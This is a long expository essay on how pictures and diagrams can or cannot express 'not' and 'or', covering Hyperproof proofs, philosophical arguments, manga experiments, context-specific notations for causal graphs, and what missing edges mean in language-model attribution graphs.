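| Observe a sentence in the picture | 2.1 | 1 |

Stronger students used Apply right after an assumption that left something open 44 times, compared with seven times among the weaker students. That is more than four times as often, even allowing for the size of the groups. Steps 2 and 3 above show this combination, in which an open picture is useful because the sentences can then fill in part of it.

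In the exam proofs, the students who were weaker at diagram puzzles went straight to complete boards and worked mostly within the picture. This suggests that people who are good at such puzzles do not simply prefer pictures. Oberlander, Stenning and Cox (1999), in *Hyperproof*, describe the stronger students as "translators" rather than "artists", because they moved information between pictures and sentences in both directions. On this view, the skill lies in knowing which details to leave open and when to return to the sentences to settle them.

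That is a plausible explanation of who benefited from the Hyperproof course, but the exam data can't confirm it, because the researchers did not teach some students to build layered proofs and compare them with others. Students who are good at puzzles may write layered proofs and gain more from the course for some other reason, such as a better general grasp of logic. The researchers doubted that greater expertise was the reason, since all the students had equal exposure to the program and the stronger ones did not finish faster.

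The groups also handled impossible cases differently. On questions with open symbols, the weaker students never used Close, the rule for ending a case because it contradicts what is known. They often confirmed that a board fitted the assumptions, but never explicitly showed that one did not. In the three-block problem, for example, a student could assume a small block in the middle and a medium one on the left, then close the case because the medium block has no medium cube beside it.

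## Manga drawings: whether a picture can say "not"

Hyperproof uses sentences rather than diagrams for facts such as "b is not large", and Peirce's graphs use a closed curve for "not". Most pictures have neither accompanying sentences nor a sign for "not", and several philosophers have argued that a picture alone therefore cannot be a denial.

Suppose we send a friend a photo of an empty station platform to tell them that no train is coming. Nothing in the photo singles out the train, because a bus and an elephant are also missing from it. The sentence "The train is not coming" mentions the train, so the friend knows what we are denying.

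### The philosophers' claim

In 1914, Ludwig Wittgenstein was working on the idea that a sentence is a kind of picture of a fact. In the entry for 26 November in the Wittgenstein Project's *Tagebücher 1914-1916*, his wartime notebooks, he asks whether one can negate a picture and answers that one can't. We can deny that a picture is correct, but doing so adds something to it. He took this to be the difference between a picture and a sentence.

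Wittgenstein thought pictures had some use for negative facts. On 1 November he had described two ways to show that two people are not fighting. We can draw them not fighting, or draw them fighting and add that this is how things are not. Such a remark can be added to any picture, but then the remark contains the "not". Drawing them not fighting means drawing them doing something else, such as shaking hands. On 25 November he noted that it is hard to avoid confusing what is not the case with what is the case instead.

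In *Pictures Have Propositional Content*, the philosopher Alex Grzankowski illustrates this difficulty with colours. To show that something isn't green, a painter has to make it some other colour, such as red. But if painting it red were enough to depict it as not green, the same painting would also depict endless other negative facts, most of which no viewer would notice. Similarly, leaving unicorns out of a painting isn't enough to depict their absence.

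Heck (2007), in *Are There Different Kinds of Content?*, made a similar point about the mental maps people use to find their way. Nobody has a map that is the negation of their map of Boston, or one that means "either my map or my wife's". Crane (2009) argues in *Is perception a propositional attitude?* that we can negate a picture only by using a non-pictorial symbol, such as the words "This is not how it was".

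Heck and Crane both argued that what we see has a different kind of content from what we believe. Grzankowski accepts the limit on pictures but denies that it supports this conclusion. A language with no word for fifteen can't express that there are fifteen coins on a table, but its sentences still make claims that are true or false. This objection seems right, and it doesn't remove the limit on pictures.

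A picture usually shows many things at once, so to negate it is to say that at least one of them is wrong. If a drawing shows a cup on a table and a cat on a chair, its negation is true when there is only a cup, only a cat, or neither. A drawing of a bare table and an empty chair shows only the last of these situations. We could draw all three separately, but no single drawing of this kind covers them, so "not" is difficult here for the same reason as "or". Heck observes that for any two maps, there is presumably another whose content is the situations that fit both, but there isn't always one for the situations that fit at least one of them.

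The difficulty disappears if only one detail is in question. If we only want to know whether there is a cup on the table, we can tell from a drawing of the bare table, just as we can tell from an empty cell in the table of printers. Pictures should therefore be best at showing that a single thing is absent.

### What people saw in the drawings

In *Visual representation of negation* (2021), Sato, Mineshima and Ueda tested whether people see negation in manga (Japanese comics). One of the researchers collected 122 images that seemed to involve negation, and the team kept the 111 that at least two of three judges accepted. In 87 of these, something was absent, as in "The cup is empty". In the other 24, something lacked a property or failed to act, as in "The signal is not green".

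The researchers recruited 459 people online and asked them to explain a given panel in as much detail as possible, with all the words hidden. The task had six versions. People saw the panel either in its sequence or alone, and it was either the original, the original without special symbols, or a comparison panel, from the same pages, that the judges considered unrelated to negation. Twenty-six of the images contained special symbols, which included crosses, question marks and broken outlines. Each person saw 26 images in one version, which gave about 24 descriptions of each image per version.

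The researchers then counted phrases that expressed negation. Among the descriptions of one panel, they counted "The boy has not been there" and "The guy just disappeared", but not "A girl is surprised to find a boy she likes".

People described a negation significantly more often than at baseline for 49 of the 87 images of absence and 8 of the 24 other images. The table shows what these 57 images needed to produce this effect.

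| What the image needed | Something absent | Property or action missing |
|---|---|---|
| Only the drawing itself | 16 | 1 |
| A sequence of panels | 29 | 5 |
| Special symbols | 2 | 0 |
| Either a sequence or symbols | 2 | 1 |
| Both a sequence and symbols | 0 | 1 |

Seventeen images therefore worked as single drawings without any symbols, and all but one of them showed an absence.

The researchers chose images that they already thought conveyed negation, so these figures don't estimate how often manga do so. An image could also differ significantly from the comparison panel without most people describing a negation. And the researchers counted many phrases that don't contain "not", including "he ran away", "my wallet was stolen" and "my hands are numb". Someone who writes "he ran away" may just be describing what the man did, so the total of 57 may overstate how many images made people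 think of something as missing.

The clearest case is a drawing of a toilet, which the researchers caption "There is no toilet paper". In a later test, all 21 people who saw it classified it as containing negation. Sato and colleagues explain such cases by background knowledge. Readers expect paper because toilets usually have it, and they notice that this one doesn't. Unmet expectations can also explain why twice as many images needed a sequence. If a boy is standing by a tree in one panel and only the tree is there in the next, readers notice that he is gone because they saw him in the earlier panel, so they don't need to know anything about boys and trees.

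### People and image models

To find out what distinguishes these drawings, the researchers ran a second experiment with 18 of them (the original 17 and one near miss) and 18 comparison panels. After two rounds of practice with feedback, 205 new participants classified about 84 percent of unfamiliar images correctly. An image-recognition network classified 61 percent correctly, where guessing would give 50. Sato and colleagues suggest that the network lacked people's background knowledge.

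That comparison is now mainly of historical interest. The network used a 2015 design, and for each test it had only 34 other drawings, plus altered copies of them, to learn what the researchers meant by negation. The human participants had written instructions and a lifetime of experience with things going missing. *Can Negation Be Depicted?* (2023), by the same team, added photographs, and again people did fairly well while an image model performed at about chance.

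Newer vision-language models learn from pictures and text together, so they have access to some of the missing knowledge. In *Can Machines and Humans Use Negation When Describing Images?* (2023), Sato and Mineshima found that one such model still used negation less well than people when writing captions. It did better when a question directed it to the relevant part of the picture, which fits the idea that an absence is hard to find unless you know what to look for.

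Later tests have focused on negation in the words that accompany pictures. *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* (2025) covers models such as CLIP, which match pictures to captions. According to AbuSaleh, Hammerla and Mehler (2026), in *Learning to Detect Cross-Modal Negation*, these models did no better than chance at telling "a cup on the table" from "no cup on the table". *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* also shows that training on artificial examples helps, so part of the problem is probably that ordinary captions rarely mention what is missing. *NegVQA* (2025) tested 20 models on 7,379 questions and found that they did much worse on questions containing a negation. As models grew, performance first fell and then rose, which is a reason to expect the larger models released since then to do better.

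### Who supplies the "not"

The manga results show that pictures can communicate negation without special signs. In *Can pictures say no or not?*, Oversteegen and Schilperoord (2014) also concluded that pictures can express negation, based on an analysis and a pilot study of advertisements.

But Wittgenstein, Heck and Crane were making a different claim, that no purely pictorial operation negates a picture the way adding "not" negates a sentence. The toilet drawing shows one particular way for a toilet to be, with the paper missing, and is not the negation of some other drawing.

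It is harder to decide whether the drawing itself expresses "There is no toilet paper" or whether readers infer it. The descriptions can't settle this, because they record only what people understood. If there were a roll on a shelf just outside the frame, the drawing would still be accurate, but "There is no toilet paper" would be false. Readers who reach that conclusion are therefore inferring more than the drawing shows.

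The drawing does rule out paper in the places it shows, since it would be inaccurate if a roll were there. But it rules out countless other things in the same way, such as a trumpet, and nobody describes it as a picture of a missing trumpet. Readers single out the paper because they expect to see it. In the table of printers, the reader can see from the heading F2 what is missing from an empty column. The toilet drawing has no heading for paper, so the reader has to think of paper without that help.

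Sentences also depend on inference. "There's no milk" usually means that there is none in the house, and the listener has to work that out. But the sentence names the milk, so the listener only has to infer where it is missing from, while someone looking at the drawing also has to infer what is missing. Sato and colleagues accept this difference. They conclude that pictures can depict negation, but that readers must infer what is being negated from knowledge the image does not directly depict. On that account, the drawing prompts a negation that the reader has to complete, which is compatible with what the philosophers said.

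### When a blank means "no"

Philosophers have had a similar disagreement about maps. If a map has mountain symbols north of a river and none to the south, most people will assume there are no mountains there. Michael Rescorla (2009), in *Predication and cartographic representation*, calls this the "Absence Intuition" and uses it to distinguish maps from sentences, because someone who says there are mountains north of the river has not denied that there are others to the south.

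However, readers don't treat every blank on a map this way. Futility Closet's *Maps and Symbols* (2022) gives the example of a map that marks only some national capitals. Nobody would conclude that the other countries have no capitals, only that the map is incomplete. The philosopher Ben Bronner, whose work the article discusses, argues that the intuition comes from confusing what a map conveys with what it literally represents.

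Swanson (2016), in *Omissive Implicature*, describes how in some contexts a speaker who doesn't say something suggests that they lacked sufficient reason to say it. If we apply this to drawings, a blank suggests only that the maker lacked sufficient reason to fill it. The thing may not exist, but the maker may also not have known about it or not have thought it worth drawing. To read the blank as a denial, we have to rule out these other explanations.

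If a map shows mountains on only one side of a river, we can usually conclude that the other side has none, because we assume that the mapmaker surveyed both sides and marked mountains wherever they were. If capitals are missing, we know that they exist, so the map must have left them out. For readers to see a "not", then, they have to expect something that could really be absent. Toilets usually have paper but sometimes run out, so a missing roll may well be part of the story. It also has to be reasonable to expect the artist to draw the thing. Comic artists often leave out the background, and readers don't conclude that the characters are standing in empty space.

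Under the closed-world assumption, readers treat every blank in a diagram, such as a railway timetable, as a denial. Without this rule, they have to judge each blank by what they know about the subject and the diagram's maker. This is difficult when the subject is unfamiliar, as with a missing arrow in a circuit graph.

A blank can also hide whether anyone has checked. Heck considers someone who goes to a place and doesn't find the object that their mental map locates there. They could correct the map by removing the object's marker. On a paper map, if there was nothing else to mark there, the spot would then look like one that nobody had visited. Crossing the marker out would show both what was missing and that someone had looked for it, but the cross would be a sign for "not".

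## Causal graphs: showing "only in this context" and "one of these directions"

In a causal graph, nodes stand for variables, such as whether a person smokes, and an arrow runs from each direct cause to its effect. According to *Causal Diagrams* (2020), a missing arrow from P to Q always means that changing P would not directly change Q for anyone in the population. Drawing an arrow is a much weaker claim, because researchers draw one if they suspect a direct effect in at least one person, or if they are merely unwilling to rule it out.

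The weak reading of arrows lets researchers draw a graph without knowing exactly how the causes work, but it doesn't let them record when a cause matters, even if they know. They also need a way to show that two variables are connected when they can't tell from the evidence which one affects the other.

### One drawing for "and", "or" and addition

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* explains an arrow from X to Y in terms of interventions, in which someone sets a variable from outside. The arrow means that there is at least one way to fix all the other variables so that changing X still changes Y.

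The encyclopedia's example is a gas grill. The gas level runs from 0 to 3, the igniter is 1 if someone presses it and 0 if not, and the flame's height is the gas level times the igniter value. If nobody presses the igniter, turning up the gas doesn't change the flame. The graph still has an arrow from gas to flame, because the gas level affects the flame when someone does press the igniter.

In another of the encyclopedia's examples, Billy and Suzy may each throw a rock at a window, and either rock would break it. This graph also has two arrows into one node, as does the graph of a restaurant bill, which is the price of the food plus the price of the drinks.

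| How the causes combine | Example | When the first cause makes a difference |
|---|---|---|
| "And" | Gas and igniter | Only if the second is present |
| "Or" | Billy's rock and Suzy's rock | Only if the second is absent |
| Addition | Food and drinks | Always |

Two yes-or-no causes could determine a yes-or-no effect by any of 16 rules. Ten of these rules depend on both causes, and all ten have the same graph. With three causes, 218 rules depend on all three and share a graph.

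### A light with two modes

Suppose a hall light responds to a motion sensor in automatic mode and to a wall switch in manual mode. Let Y be whether the light is on, C the mode, X₁ whether someone is moving in the hall, and X₂ whether the switch is on. The parts occasionally fail, so the table gives probabilities.

| Mode (C) | Someone moving (X₁) | Switch on (X₂) | Probability that the light is on |
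|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic | Yes | Yes | 0.95 |
| Automatic | Yes | No | 0.95 |
| Automatic | No | Yes | 0.10 |
| Automatic | No | No | 0.10 |
| Manual | Yes | Yes | 0.99 |
| Manual | Yes | No | 0.01 |
| Manual | No | Yes | 0.99 |
| Manual | No | No | 0.01 |

In automatic mode, the switch has no bearing on the light once we know whether someone is moving. In symbols, where the bar means "given":

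P(Y | X₁, X₂, C = automatic) = P(Y | X₁, C = automatic)

This is *context-specific independence*, in which one variable has no bearing on another when a third takes a certain value, though it may otherwise. Boutilier, Friedman and colleagues (1996), in *Context-Specific Independence in Bayesian Networks*, gave the formal definition. Y is independent of X given Z in the context C = c if

P(Y | X, Z, C = c) = P(Y | Z, C = c)

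for all values of X and Z that can occur in that context. Ordinary conditional independence requires the same equation for every value of C. The switch fails that stricter test because it matters in manual mode, so the plain graph must keep its arrow. It must also keep the arrows from the sensor and the mode.

### Trees behind the nodes

Boutilier and colleagues were working on Bayesian networks, which combine a graph of this kind with a table of probabilities for each node. They proposed replacing the table with a tree of questions. For the light, four endpoints, or leaves, are enough:

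- Automatic mode
  - Someone moving: 0.95
  - Nobody moving: 0.10
- Manual mode
  - Switch on: 0.99
  - Switch off: 0.01

To find out whether a cause matters in a given context, we follow the branches that fit that context. If the cause doesn't appear on any of them, we can delete its arrow for that context. Doing this throughout the network gives an ordinary graph for the context, which we can read by the usual rules.

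The order of the questions matters. If we ask about movement first, we have to ask about the mode on both branches, and then about the switch wherever the mode is manual, which gives a tree with six leaves. In manual mode, every path goes through the question about movement, so the test no longer shows that movement is irrelevant. The reader can still see this from the probabilities, but only by comparing leaves on different branches. Boutilier and colleagues note that in the worst case a tree can be exponentially larger than the shortest logical description.

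In an example from *Exploiting Contextual Independence In Probabilistic Inference* (Poole and Zhang, 2003), a tree describes how a node depends on its four causes with six numbers instead of 16. But the tree belongs to a single node and isn't part of the graph, so someone who sees only the arrows can't tell which causes matter only in certain contexts.

### Labels on the arrows

In *Labeled Directed Acyclic Graphs*, Pensar, Nyman and colleagues (2013) put the information in labels on the arrows. (In a directed acyclic graph, or DAG, every edge has a direction and no route along the arrows leads back to its start.) Each label lists the settings of the other causes under which the arrow has no effect. In the graph of the light, the arrow from the sensor is labeled "manual" and the arrow from the switch is labeled "automatic".

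Their own example, taken from earlier work, is about a guard watching workers, visitors and spies approach a building. The guard can see each person's gender and whether they wear a badge. Spies always wear badges and visitors never do, but among workers, women wear them more often than men. Badge-wearing therefore depends on gender only among workers. The plain graph needs 11 probabilities: two for the type of person, three for gender within each type, and six for badges within each combination of type and gender. The label "spy, visitor" on the arrow from gender to badge reduces the six badge probabilities to four, for a total of nine.

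An older solution uses a separate graph for each context, much as Euler drew three cases. Pensar and colleagues get the same nine numbers from one drawing. Labels can also show some patterns that a tree can show only by repeating branches.

In the grill graph, the arrow from igniter to flame is labeled "gas off", and the arrow from gas is labeled "igniter not pressed". In the window graph, the arrow from Suzy's throw is labeled "Billy throws", because her throw makes no difference if he throws, and the arrow from Billy's throw is labeled "Suzy throws". The restaurant bill graph has no labels. The labels therefore distinguish "and", "or" and addition in these cases, but they don't identify every rule. For example, a graph for "one or the other but not both" has no labels either, because each cause always matters.

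Labels can become long. If an effect has five yes-or-no causes, the label on one arrow has to pick out some of the 16 settings of the other four, and there are five arrows to label. Readers also have to remember that a label gives the cases where the arrow *doesn't* apply.

### Boxes that switch on and off

Minka and Winn (2008), in *Gates*, enclose part of a graph in a dashed box and connect the box by a line to a selector variable. The contents apply only when the selector equals the value written on the box, called its key. For the light, the selector is the mode. We draw one box with the key "automatic" around the link from sensor to light, and another with the key "manual" around the link from switch to light.

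Gates have an exact mathematical meaning. In the graphs that Minka and Winn mainly use, each link stands for a factor, and multiplying the factors gives the overall probability. A gate raises the factors inside it to the power 1 when it is on and to the power 0 when it is off. Any positive number to the power 0 is 1, so the factors inside a gate that is off don't affect the product.

A box inside another applies only when both conditions hold, so nesting means "and". Boxes can't partly overlap, and a box can't contain its own selector. These rules prevent ambiguity, but they make "or" awkward. If a link works in automatic mode or after dark, we need a box for automatic mode and another for manual mode, with an "after dark" box inside the manual one. We then draw the link twice, once in the automatic box and once in the "after dark" box.

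Minka and Winn also use gates when nobody knows whether a link exists. In a genetic study, for example, the selector can represent whether a gene variant affects a trait, and the calculation then gives the probability that it does. Winn (2012), in *Causality with Gates*, applies the notation to interventions. When someone sets a variable from outside, its usual causes stop influencing it, so an intervention is a context that switches arrows off. The notation could also represent a connection in a neural circuit that works only on some inputs.

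In 2008, Minka and Winn observed that three earlier notations for context, including one with labelled graphs, had not been widely adopted. They thought a successful notation would have to be simple and work with the diagrams and algorithms people already used.

### Drawing every possible course of events

*Chain event graphs* have nodes for situations instead of variables. To draw one with the software described in *stCEG* (2025), the user starts with an event tree that has a path for each combination of values. The user then makes a *staged tree* by giving the same colour to situations from which the next variable has the same probabilities. Finally, the user merges situations from which everything that follows is the same, which produces the chain event graph.

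An event tree for the light that branches on mode, movement, switch and light, in that order, has 15 branching points and 16 endpoints. Eight of the branching points are for the light, but they need only four colours, one for each leaf of the earlier tree. If the mode, movement and switch are independent of each other, merging reduces the tree to 11 nodes, compared with four in the plain causal graph.

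The main drawback of an event tree is its size. Ten yes-or-no variables give 1,024 endpoints, and merging situations helps only as far as they really are alike. But the tree can leave out combinations that can't occur, and its colours can show patterns that arrows can't show. *Bayesian Causal Effect Estimation for Categorical Data using Staged Tree Models* (2025) mentions *partial* independence, in which a variable makes no difference as long as it stays within some of its values. A heater with settings "off", "eco" and "full" would be an example if "off" and "eco" had the same effect on the room.

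*Staged Event Trees for Transparent Treatment Effect Estimation* (2025) also uses these trees to calculate the effects of actions, by replacing the probabilities on the treatment branches and then multiplying along each path. The colours usually have to be estimated from data, and *Estimating Staged Event Tree Models via Hierarchical Clustering on the Simplex* (2026) does this by grouping situations with similar probabilities.

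### What a plain graph can make people miss

Leaving out the context can lead researchers to conclude that they need an experiment when they don't. Chen and Darwiche (2025), in *On the Granularity of Causal Effect Identifiability*, study when researchers can calculate the effect of an intervention from observations alone. The usual tests take a causal graph as input and assume nothing about contexts, since context-specific independence "cannot be captured using the language of causal graphs".

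One of their examples concerns flight delays. We want to know the effect of X on Y, but a hidden variable, the country of departure, may influence both. From the graph alone, we can't separate the effect of X from the influence of the country. Now suppose that the country has no influence on X for short flights and no direct influence on Y for long ones. Within each group, the hidden route between X and Y is broken at one end, and we can calculate the effect as a weighted average:

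P(Y if we set X) = P(short) × P(Y | X, short) + P(long) × P(Y | X, long)

The calculation also needs the assumption that every flight is either short or long, which is a form of the closed-world assumption about the values of a variable. The formula would fail if there could also be medium flights, about which we know nothing.

In other cases, the extra knowledge lets us calculate only part of an effect. Chen and Darwiche describe a company that ignores degrees when it sets salaries for entry-level staff. Their graph has hidden variables for age and degree. Knowing the salary rule, we can calculate the probability that ten or more years' experience would lead to an entry-level job with low pay. We can't do the same for senior jobs, where the degree still affects salary. A plain graph can't show this difference because it uses the same arrows for both kinds of job.

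Chen and Darwiche assume the contexts are known. *Context-Specific Causal Graph Discovery with Unobserved Contexts* (2025) addresses the harder problem of finding context-specific graphs when nobody has recorded which context each observation came from.

### Interaction in medical research

Epidemiologists study a broader version of the problem. They say that two causes *interact* if the effect of one depends on the level of the other, even if that effect never disappears. Whether two causes interact can depend on how we measure effects. Suppose the risk of a disease is 1 percent with neither cause, 2 percent with the first alone, 3 percent with the second alone, and 6 percent with both. The first cause doubles the risk with or without the second, so there is no interaction if we compare ratios. But it adds one percentage point without the second cause and three with it, so there is an interaction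 if we compare differences. Context-specific independence avoids this ambiguity, because if a cause has an effect in only one of two contexts, its effect differs between them on both scales.

Clarice Weinberg suggested in 2007 that an arrow could point at another arrow to show that one cause changes the effect of the other. This is easy to understand, but Attia, Holliday and Oldmeadow (2022), in *A proposal for capturing interaction and effect modification using DAGs*, object that standard software can't draw such a graph and the standard rules don't cover it. VanderWeele and Robins (2007), in *Directed Acyclic Graphs, Sufficient Causes, and the Properties of Conditioning*, instead added nodes for combinations of causes that are enough to produce the outcome. According to Attia and colleagues, that method works only for yes-or-no variables.

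*A directed acyclic graph for interactions* (Nilsson, Bonander and colleagues, 2020) keeps the ordinary arrows but replaces the outcome with the size of a treatment's effect. An arrow from smoking to "effect of warfarin on stroke" then means that smoking changes how well the drug works. The graph can also show that a trait is associated with a treatment's effect without causing it to change. Suppose a gene influences both hair colour and how much weight people lose after surgery. The benefit of surgery will vary with hair colour, but the graph has no arrow from hair colour to the benefit, because dyeing one's hair would change nothing. This method requires a second graph alongside the first, and the second graph holds only for the scale chosen to measure the effect. Nilsson and colleagues also assume that all interactions involve the treatment.

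Attia and colleagues prefer a single graph with an extra node for the combination. For smoking (E), asbestos (G) and lung cancer (D), arrows run from E and G to the node E × G, and another runs from E × G to D. If neither cause works alone, we leave out the direct arrows from E and G to D. Their example is phenylketonuria, which requires both phenylalanine in the diet and the lack of an enzyme to break it down.

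Ordinary software can draw this, but the arrow from E to D now stands for the effect of smoking at one particular level of asbestos, such as none, instead of the average effect in the population. The new node is also unusual because E and G together determine its value, so nobody could change E × G while leaving E and G as they are. Attia and colleagues argue that its arrows are probabilistic like any others, because smoking alone doesn't determine whether both exposures are present, but that is true only of each arrow considered separately. The number of nodes can also grow quickly, since ten causes have 45 possible pairs.

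Causal graphs have no standard way to show that an effect depends on context. *Causal effect of chemotherapy received dose intensity on survival outcome* (2024) reports "no unanimous consensus" and prints two versions side by side, one with an arrow pointing to another arrow and one with an extra node. *Heat, humidity and health impacts* (2024) uses the extra node, while *Regression-Based Proximal Reconciliation of Conflicting Trials with Unmeasured Effect Modifiers* (2026) puts an effect in place of the outcome.

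### Three graphs in one undirected chain

All these notations require knowing how the causes combine. Researchers who infer a graph from data often don't know which way its arrows point. Suppose they have measured A, B and C, and the data suggest direct links between A and B and between B and C, but not between A and C. There are four ways to direct the two links.

| Graph | A and C when B is unknown | A and C when B is known |
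|---|---|---|
| A → B → C | Related | Independent |
| A ← B ← C | Related | Independent |
| A ← B → C | Related | Independent |
| A → B ← C | Independent | Related |

The last graph differs because its arrows meet at B. For instance, a flat battery and an empty tank may be unrelated. But if we know the car won't start, finding that the battery is fine makes an empty tank more likely.

The other three graphs imply the same independences, so no amount of data about independence can distinguish them. Verma and Pearl (1990), in *Equivalence and Synthesis of Causal Models*, found a way to check this from the drawings alone. As *Towards Realistic Models of Change* (2026) states it, two graphs are equivalent if and only if they have the same links, ignoring direction, and the same *v-structures*. A v-structure is a place where arrows from two unlinked nodes meet, as at B in the last graph.

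Researchers draw the whole group of three as A — B — C. *Membership Testing in Markov Equivalence Classes via Independence Query Oracles* (2024) defines an edge as undirected if some graph in the group directs it one way and another directs it the other way. An undirected edge therefore means "one direction or the other".

If we read each edge separately, however, two undirected edges give four graphs, including A → B ← C. The researchers know that at most one of the arrows points into B, but marks on single elements can't express that kind of link, as the printer table showed. The missing information is in the reading rule, which *Polynomial-Time Algorithms for Counting and Sampling Markov Equivalent DAGs with Applications* (2022) gives as replacing every undirected edge with an arrow, without creating a loop or a new v-structure.

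The rule excludes more as the drawing grows. In an undirected chain of ten nodes, the nine edges have 512 combinations of directions, but only ten are allowed. The arrows must all lead away from a single starting node, because otherwise two would point at the same node. So if an experiment shows that the first node in the chain affects the second, every other arrow must point the same way along the chain. The reader has to work this out, because adding the first arrowhead doesn't change how the other edges are drawn.

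In a triangle of undirected edges, all three nodes are linked, so there can be no v-structure. The rule excludes only the two combinations of directions that form a loop, leaving six of the eight. The edges look the same as in the chain, but the reader has to apply a different part of the rule. Counting the graphs a large drawing represents is hard by eye, and the 2022 paper provides an efficient algorithm for it.

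The notation works well because it fits the groups of graphs that independence data leave open, but it can't express every "or". Suppose we learned from another source that B passes an influence along the chain, but not in which direction. Then either A → B → C or A ← B ← C is correct. As with two linked cells in a table, no combination of marks leaves open exactly these two graphs, so we would have to draw both.

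The direction of an undirected edge may still be discoverable. Experiments can settle it, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists assumptions about the form of the relationships that can too. The method also assumes that when variables look independent, it is because they have no open connection in the graph, not because two effects happen to cancel out.

### Circles at the ends of arrows

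So far, the researchers have assumed that no hidden variable affects two of the measured ones. Without that assumption, a hidden common cause is a third possible explanation for a link between X and Y, represented by a two-headed arrow (X ↔ Y). Even the v-structure X → Y ← Z becomes less certain, because X ↔ Y ↔ Z implies the same independences.

All the remaining graphs have arrowheads at Y, which an undirected edge can't show, but they differ at the other ends. Researchers therefore mark each end of an edge separately. An arrowhead at Y means that Y is not a cause of X, a plain end at X means that X is a cause of Y, and a small circle leaves the end open. With "o" for the circle, the drawing is X o→ Y ←o Z. Here each circle can independently become a plain end or an arrowhead, so the drawing stands for four graphs.

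In the chain, the choices again depend on each other. When hidden causes are possible, we draw it as A o—o B o—o C. If we ignore complications from how the sample was selected, each edge can be →, ← or ↔, which makes nine combinations. Four of them have two arrowheads at B and are excluded, leaving five. The circles show uncertainty in finer detail, but the reader still needs a rule about the whole graph to know which combinations are excluded.

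A circle could also mean either that the data can't settle the end or only that the procedure hasn't worked it out. Researchers had to prove theorems to rule out the second reading. *A Characterization of Markov Equivalence Classes for Directed Acyclic Graphs* (2012) describes earlier rules that find every arrowhead shared by all the graphs in a group, and adds rules that find every shared plain end. Any circle that remains after applying all these rules marks an end on which the graphs disagree. *Relational Causal Discovery with Latent Confounders* (2025) notes that one earlier notation did not distinguish circles from plain ends. In that notation, a reader can't tell whether X is known to be a cause of Y or only might be.

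## Attribution graphs: showing that a feature matters only in some contexts

Putting a label or a switch on an arrow in a causal graph requires knowing which variable does the switching. Nobody wrote down the rules that a language model (the kind of neural network behind a chatbot) follows, so researchers have to work out from its activity what influences what. One way is to draw an *attribution graph*, a circuit graph for a single prompt (the text given to the model). Its edges give the direct effect of one active feature on another or on the output. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), from the AI company Anthropic, sets out the method, and several other groups have since reproduced it.

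### How researchers build the graph

A language model reads text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and scores every token that might come next. Its layers consist mainly of *attention heads* and *MLPs* (multi-layer perceptrons). Attention heads carry information from one token's position to another, and each head's *attention pattern* determines how much it takes from each position. MLPs process the information at each position separately. A single MLP unit often responds to several unrelated things, so a graph of these units would be hard to read.

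Building an attribution graph takes six steps:

1. **Replace the MLPs.** Researchers train a second network to reproduce the MLPs' outputs from a large set of features, with only a few active at a time. The largest one that Ameisen and colleagues trained for the model Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on an average token.
2. **Correct the result for one prompt.** The replacement is imperfect. In a smaller research model, it led to the same next token as the original on only half of a set of test prompts. The researchers therefore add back whatever the features miss on the chosen prompt, so that the outputs match exactly. These corrections become *error nodes* in the graph.
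3. **Freeze the attention patterns.** They are held at their values from the original run, as are the numbers the model divides by when it rescales its activity (*normalisation*).
4. **Calculate the edges.** Between any two features, there is now only multiplication by fixed numbers and addition. The edge from a source *s* to a target *t* is A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t), where a(s) is how active the source is and w(s→t) is how much each unit of it adds to the target. The edges into a feature add up to its total input, and the feature is active if this passes a threshold.
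5. **Prune.** Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. By default, the researchers keep the nodes that account for about 80 percent of the influence on the output, and then the edges that account for about 98 percent of what remains. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one edge in 500.
6. **Group similar features.** Researchers combine features that play the same role on this prompt into a single box, usually by hand.

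Ameisen and colleagues' first example is the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the model completes with "DAG". The graph has three main paths, which start at "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" and pass through features for saying each word's first letter. Three features are active on "Digital", and they respond to the word in different cases and contexts. The researchers put these three features in one box because only the word's first letter matters here.

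They tried to automate the grouping but found no method that covered every case. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) proposes a way to reduce the manual work. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) automate the whole step in *ADAG*, grouping features that depend on similar input tokens and have similar effects on the output.

### A record of one run

Both parts of an edge's value depend on the prompt. The source's activity a(s) can change with every new text, and w(s→t) includes the frozen attention patterns. The graph therefore shows what happened on this prompt, but not when it would happen again. Ameisen and colleagues call it only "locally valid". A review by Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues from five organisations describes attribution graphs as "execution traces". Such a graph can show how a model adds 57 and 39, but not directly how it adds numbers in general.

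Neither an arrow in a causal graph nor one in an attribution graph can show that a cause matters only in some contexts. The first doesn't show in which contexts the cause matters, and the second shows an effect in one known context but not whether it occurs in others.

Box labels can make a graph seem more general than it is. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature active on all of them, but found none. A researcher could draw a box labelled "say 'during'" in all twelve graphs, but the box would contain different features in different graphs.

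### What a missing arrow can mean

A reader who makes the closed-world assumption takes a missing arrow to mean that one feature had no influence on another. An arrow may be missing for at least five reasons, and only one of them justifies that conclusion.

| Why the arrow is missing | Is "no influence" correct? |
|---|---|
| The source had no direct effect on the target | Yes, for direct effects on this prompt |
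| Pruning removed the arrow | No, though its estimated influence on the chosen output was small |
| One of the features was inactive | Not if its inactivity mattered |
| The source affected where attention went | No |
| The effect ran through something the features failed to capture | No |

Even in the first case, the source may affect the target through other features.

Researchers choose how heavily to prune a graph. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) calculates edges only for the 7,500 most influential features, partly because larger graphs are hard to fit in memory. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) keeps 4,096 features, then prunes further to retain 80 percent of node influence and 95 percent of edge influence. An arrow could therefore appear in one group's graph and be missing from another's, even for the same model and prompt.

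Pruning also depends on which output the graph explains. A model may recognise that a quotation is abusive and still continue the text with a harmless word. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, built graphs that explain this recognition instead of the next token. They measured it with a *probe*, a simple classifier that reads a concept from the model's activity. When they switched off the features in Gemma-2-2B that appeared only in the graph for abusive language, the average probe score fell from 102.5 to 41.3, but the next token never changed. A graph of the next token would have omitted these features, although they contributed much to recognising abuse.

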